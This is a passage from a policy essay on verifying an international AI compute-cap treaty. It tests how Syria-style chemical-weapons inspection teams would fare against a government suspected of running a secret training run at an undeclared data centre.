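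Evaluators who know so much become targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of its credits for public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes no sensitive information was taken but called both incidents near-misses. An international inspectorate holding secrets from rival states would attract more capable attackers, and governments might stop admitting its staff after one serious leak.

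No treaty obliges either company to continue, and the evaluators have no right to investigate suspicions about another company or country. They can examine what a cooperative company shows them, but a government that wanted to train a forbidden model in secret would not invite them.

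## A suspected secret AI training run, tested against the Syrian methods

The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work by invitation, but a treaty inspectorate would also have to deal with governments that wanted to keep it out. The hypothetical case below tests how well the Syrian methods would work against such a government.

Suppose a treaty caps every training run at 10²⁵ operations. One member has declared twelve data centres. Another member suspects it has a thirteenth, with 100,000 chips, where someone is training a model beyond the cap. The three questions from Syria become whether the country has declared all its data centres, whether anyone has carried out a forbidden run or caused harm with the resulting model, and which company or agency was responsible.

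### What a declaration team could ask for

A team like the Declaration Assessment Team (DAT) would begin by asking for serial numbers, purchase and disposal records, and logs of what each declared cluster of chips had been used for. If manufacturers had sold a million chips to buyers in the country and the declaration covered only 900,000, the team could ask about the other 100,000 without knowing where they were.

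It could also use what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. Each data centre keeps a registry of its chips' work, and inspectors verify enough of it to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. This would help if someone had hidden the run inside a declared site, but it would not detect a run at an undeclared thirteenth site.

Public records are not yet good enough for the first kind of check. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an inventory that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would still be enough for ten sites of this size. Governments with access to customs and sales records should be able to trace more chips.

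The suspect might answer that the missing chips had broken and been scrapped, much as Syria said it had converted or used up its bombs. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would count broken chips as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, and would require members to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Under these rules, a government that said it had scrapped 100,000 chips on its own would be admitting a breach. The rules could not help with chips scrapped before the treaty began. The DAT had the same problem with many of Syria's old munitions.

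The suspect might instead amend its declaration, call the thirteenth site an oversight and say that its chips only ran chatbots. When Syria declared weapons late, inspectors could at least see them destroyed. But by the time the suspect declared a data centre, the training run might be over and the model copied elsewhere.

Even this first stage would expose secrets of the kind Daley describes, such as which sites do military work. Activity logs would also show when a company starts and stops its largest projects, which its competitors would want to know.

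### What fact-finders would have to see

The Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) usually began with reports of illness or death. A forbidden training run harms nobody while it is going on, so a fact-finding team would need evidence from the site or from people who had worked there.

Inspectors would have to work out how large the run was. A common rule of thumb for a standard language model is to multiply the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) it learned from, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the cap. With 5 trillion tokens, the run would have taken 6 × 10²⁴ and been legal. Inspectors who found the finished model could count its parameters but not the tokens it was trained on. To establish the number of tokens, they would need the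 training records, and enough of the code and data to rerun part of the work and check that the records were genuine.

Secrecy is a much bigger problem here than with chemical samples. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) singles out models, data and code as the information that inspections must protect from theft, and fact-finders would need to examine all three. A rival gains little from a vial of contaminated soil, but a rival with a copy of a model's weights (its final parameter values) has the model itself. If inspectors sent the weights to two laboratories, as the OPCW does with samples, the second would be another place to steal them from. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore forbids inspectors to take data out of a training facility they are monitoring, so the most important evidence would stay on the suspect's premises.

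If the run was still going on, inspectors could start with a less intrusive check, measuring the site's power use. Chips in a large training run alternate between heavy calculation and exchanging results about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with this cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a way to pick out this rhythm with a meter on the site's power supply, outside the operator's control. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The most effective disguise escaped detection over a full day in 13 per cent of runs, but in small-scale tests it required roughly two to four times as much computing to get the same result.

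Inspectors waiting outside the thirteenth data centre could use such a meter if the government let them attach it to the incoming cable. They would learn that something inside was drawing power in the rhythm of training, but not what it was or how long it had been running. Some other loads have a similar rhythm, and the method still needs a trial at a real data centre.

A harmful incident would be closer to the FFM's usual work. If an AI system had attacked hospital computers in another country, the victims could give inspectors the malicious code and their network records, so the inspectors could examine the attack without the suspect's help. But evidence of the attack would not prove that the model used had exceeded the cap. The attacker might have used a smaller model or one that anybody could download.

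### Finding out who did it

An attribution team would look for the people who ordered, paid for and ran the training. It would want purchase orders, payrolls, company ownership records and login records from the machines. Chip serial numbers might lead to a buyer, but the buyer may not be the user. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large data centres, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 site and Anthropic as its user.

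The Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) could name a Syrian brigade because so few units flew the aircraft in question. The pool of suspects for a secret AI training run would also be small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff between them, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. If several of those people had left their jobs and moved to the same remote town, that would be a useful lead, but not proof.

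The team would see customer lists, contracts with security services and the names of employees. The names are the most dangerous of these, because a government could punish an employee it identified as the source of a leak.

Under the draft treaty, a state must not allow anyone in its jurisdiction to exceed the cap, so it would be in breach whichever company or agency was responsible. Attribution would matter more for setting penalties and for judging whether the government had organised the run or failed to notice it. A government could plausibly overlook a small cluster in a warehouse, but 100,000 chips would be harder to miss because they would use about as much electricity as a small city.

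### The cost of delay

The inspections at Barzah and Jamrayah began 38 days after the OPCW first notified Syria. Suppose the thirteenth data centre kept training for that long, and each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It would complete:

100,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 38 × 86,400 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations

That is 13 times the cap and about a quarter of the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI gives for Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of.

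The assumed speed suits an older chip, NVIDIA's H100, which has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and might reasonably achieve 40 per cent of that in a large training run. NVIDIA lists a peak of 4 × 10¹⁵ for its current Rubin chip in comparable arithmetic, so at the same 40 per cent a Rubin would do about four times as much. Rubin's peak is more than four times higher again if developers accept less precise arithmetic.

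The assumed number of chips is modest for an openly declared site. A single data centre first reached the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, and Epoch AI found that the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024. By November 2026 the largest site had about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The hypothetical site would need about 100 megawatts if it used H100s.

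However, 100 megawatts is a lot for a secret site. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, largely because of their cooling equipment. They think concealing 100,000 H100s would be difficult, though they cannot rule it out. The suspect could get the same output from about 25,000 Rubins using roughly 63 megawatts. It could also use a tenth of the computing power, which would be much easier to hide and would still exceed the cap within 38 days.

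| Time before inspectors get in | 100,000 chips at the assumed speed | 100,000 Rubins at 40 per cent of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, the limit in the draft treaty | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 days, the longest wait under the chemical treaty after the state learns the location | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 38 days, as at Barzah and Jamrayah | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 5.3 × 10²⁶ |

The cap determines whether a few days matter. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals with a fixed limit, of which one would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, one above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁷. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described 10²⁶ as the emerging standard for extra legal scrutiny. At the assumed speed, the site would pass 10²⁴ in seven hours, 10²⁵ in about three days, 10²⁶ in 29 days and 10²⁷ in 289 days. No inspectorate could reach a site this large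 in time to prevent a breach of the lowest cap. It could only find the breach afterwards or limit how far the run went. With a cap of 10²⁷, inspectors who waited 38 days might still have months to stop the run.

These figures assume that the suspect keeps training after it learns that inspectors are coming. It might instead stop and remove the evidence. It could also train for 33 days, completing 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, and then spend five days removing the evidence.

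### What would be left to find

Chemical weapons leave physical evidence that is hard to remove completely, such as the blood, soil and cylinders that the FFM examined. Chips keep no comparable trace of their past work, so after a thorough wipe inspectors could not tell from the hardware whether the chips had been used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

The trained model is the most important evidence and the easiest to remove. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. It would fit on a portable drive, and sending it abroad over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about 27 minutes. Under the draft treaty, officials may search people and vehicles leaving a suspected site during the 24 hours before inspectors enter. A sensible operator would send the model out by cable, which the clause does not mention.

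The building is much harder to hide. A site with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. If a lorry holds 100 servers, the operator would need 125 loads to remove them all, and the cooling plant and power lines would remain.

| Evidence | How a suspect could remove it | What a preservation order could secure |
|---|---|---|
| Power records | Delete its own copies; lean on the electricity company for the rest | The electricity company's records, if inspectors copy them quickly |
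| Chip and training logs | Delete or rewrite them within minutes | Backups that inspectors have sealed |
| Weights | Copy them elsewhere, then delete the originals | One sealed copy, but no assurance that others do not exist |
| Chips and buildings | Drive the chips away over several days | Chips left in place under seals and cameras |
| Staff | Transfer, threaten or coach them | A list of names and a right to interview them in private |

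Inspectors could detect tampering with sealed files without reading them. A standard technique is to compute a short code, or hash, from each file. The hash does not reveal the contents, but it changes if anyone alters them, so inspectors could record it on the first day and check it months later. It would not show that the file was genuine to begin with, and the FFM had the same problem with the soil from Khan Shaykhun.

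Electricity records would give a rough check on the logs. A site drawing 100 megawatts for 38 days uses about 91 gigawatt-hours, enough for the 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations calculated above if its chips are H100s. If the logs showed only a tenth of that number of operations, the operator would have to explain the difference. But a site with its own generator might have no outside records of its electricity use.

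Inspectors must be able to enforce an order to preserve evidence. Syria's government agreed to preserve munition remnants, but they went to a smelter. An AI inspectorate would therefore need to install seals and cameras immediately, and get copies of any outside records, before starting a long correspondence about the rest. Sealing the weights would preserve the model the treaty was meant to prevent, but destroying them would remove the best evidence, and nobody could be sure that no other copies existed.

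That leaves the staff, who may be the best source. Scher and colleagues found that the technical papers on recent large models each list between about 170 and 1,100 contributors. A secret project might need fewer people, but some of them would know what they had worked on, and a government could not erase that knowledge. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but cannot say how well they would work with loyal employees.

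The draft treaty offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But it also allows a researcher's home state to oversee interviews about banned research, supposedly to prevent misconduct. That is a bad idea, because a researcher with an official in the room would be under the same kind of pressure as the medical staff in Douma.

### For and against teams created for the case

The strongest argument for the Syrian approach is that it lets the inspectorate begin with a small request. It could ask about missing chips without any government making an accusation or revealing its intelligence, whereas a formal challenge would bring the whole dispute into the open on the first day. If the answers were poor, the inspectorate could ask to attach a power meter outside the building, then to see the logs, and only then to examine code and weights. Each step exposes more secrets, so the next makes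 sense only if serious doubt remains.

Narrow mandates help in the same way. Fact-finders who only had to decide whether a run had exceeded the cap would not need the company's contracts, and the attribution team would not need the training data. But the first team may not collect what the second will need, as the Khan Shaykhun case showed. Temporary teams can also change their methods faster than governments can amend a treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think AI inspection rules would need continuous revision, because the technology changes every six to 24 months.

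However, every step depends on the host country's consent. A country with a secret data centre could refuse visas and reject dates, as Assad's government did, while the chips kept running. Even if the host cooperated, an inspection might not settle the matter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today but labour-intensive. It also cites a judgement that the most demanding audits, which combine short-notice visits with hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

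Slowness is the more serious objection. The DAT worked for 11 years and left 19 issues open. Creating a team also takes time. About 19 months passed between the end of the Joint Investigative Mechanism in November 2017 and the IIT's first work in June 2019. In that time, the hypothetical data centre could complete about 2 × 10²⁷ operations, twice the highest cap in the four proposals. Members would also argue over the new team's authority, as they did over the IIT's, and they would already know who the suspect was.

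A treaty could avoid much of this by establishing the three teams in advance, with staff, equipment and agreed powers, though the suspect could still refuse to let them in. The teams would no longer be ad hoc, but they could keep what worked in Syria, including separate mandates and the ability to start work without an accuser.

### If the suspect is the United States or China

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would at first give only the United States and China seats on its Executive Council, and a challenge inspection would need the consent of both. Either could therefore block an inspection of itself, whereas the chemical weapons treaty gives the accused no vote. The draft also gives the inspected country a say in choosing the inspectors, so a suspect could lawfully influence who inspects it, as Assad's government tried to do by refusing visas.

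The draft makes these concessions because an AI treaty would achieve little without both countries, and neither is likely to join on worse terms. But they also rule out the ways the OPCW got around obstruction. The OPCW's Director-General set up two teams on his own authority, whereas under the draft any Council member could veto the technical staff's decisions. The OPCW's full membership created the IIT by a two-thirds vote, and the draft gives the other members no comparable vote.

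If the treaty did allow such a vote, the new team would probably have to work from outside the country, as the IIT did while Assad was in power. The IIT had fragments, witnesses and samples from Syria's stockpile. The new team would have no such evidence from a data centre deep inside the United States or China. It could study satellite pictures and chip sales, and hope that an employee escaped with documents.

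Other governments might also decide not to press the matter, as Britain did over Russia's suspected undeclared programme after Salisbury. Suspending a great power's voting rights would hardly deter it. Cutting off its supply of new chips would hurt it more, because one Dutch company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines and one Taiwanese company makes almost all the best processors. But the Netherlands and Taiwan would have to be willing to confront the United States or China, and the 100,000 chips already in the building would keep working.

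The two countries would have a reason to cooperate that Syria never had, because each would want to inspect the other and a government that refused access could expect to be refused in return. This might keep inspections going in ordinary times, but it is a weaker incentive for a government that is cheating and thinks a few more weeks will give it a decisive lead.

Measures that both sides had accepted before any dispute, such as chip registers and power meters at declared sites, would be more dependable than a team that needed the suspect's approval during the dispute. These measures would make it harder to run forbidden training at the twelve declared data centres. To find the undeclared thirteenth, other countries would still need to notice the missing chips, recognise the building from above or hear from someone who worked there.
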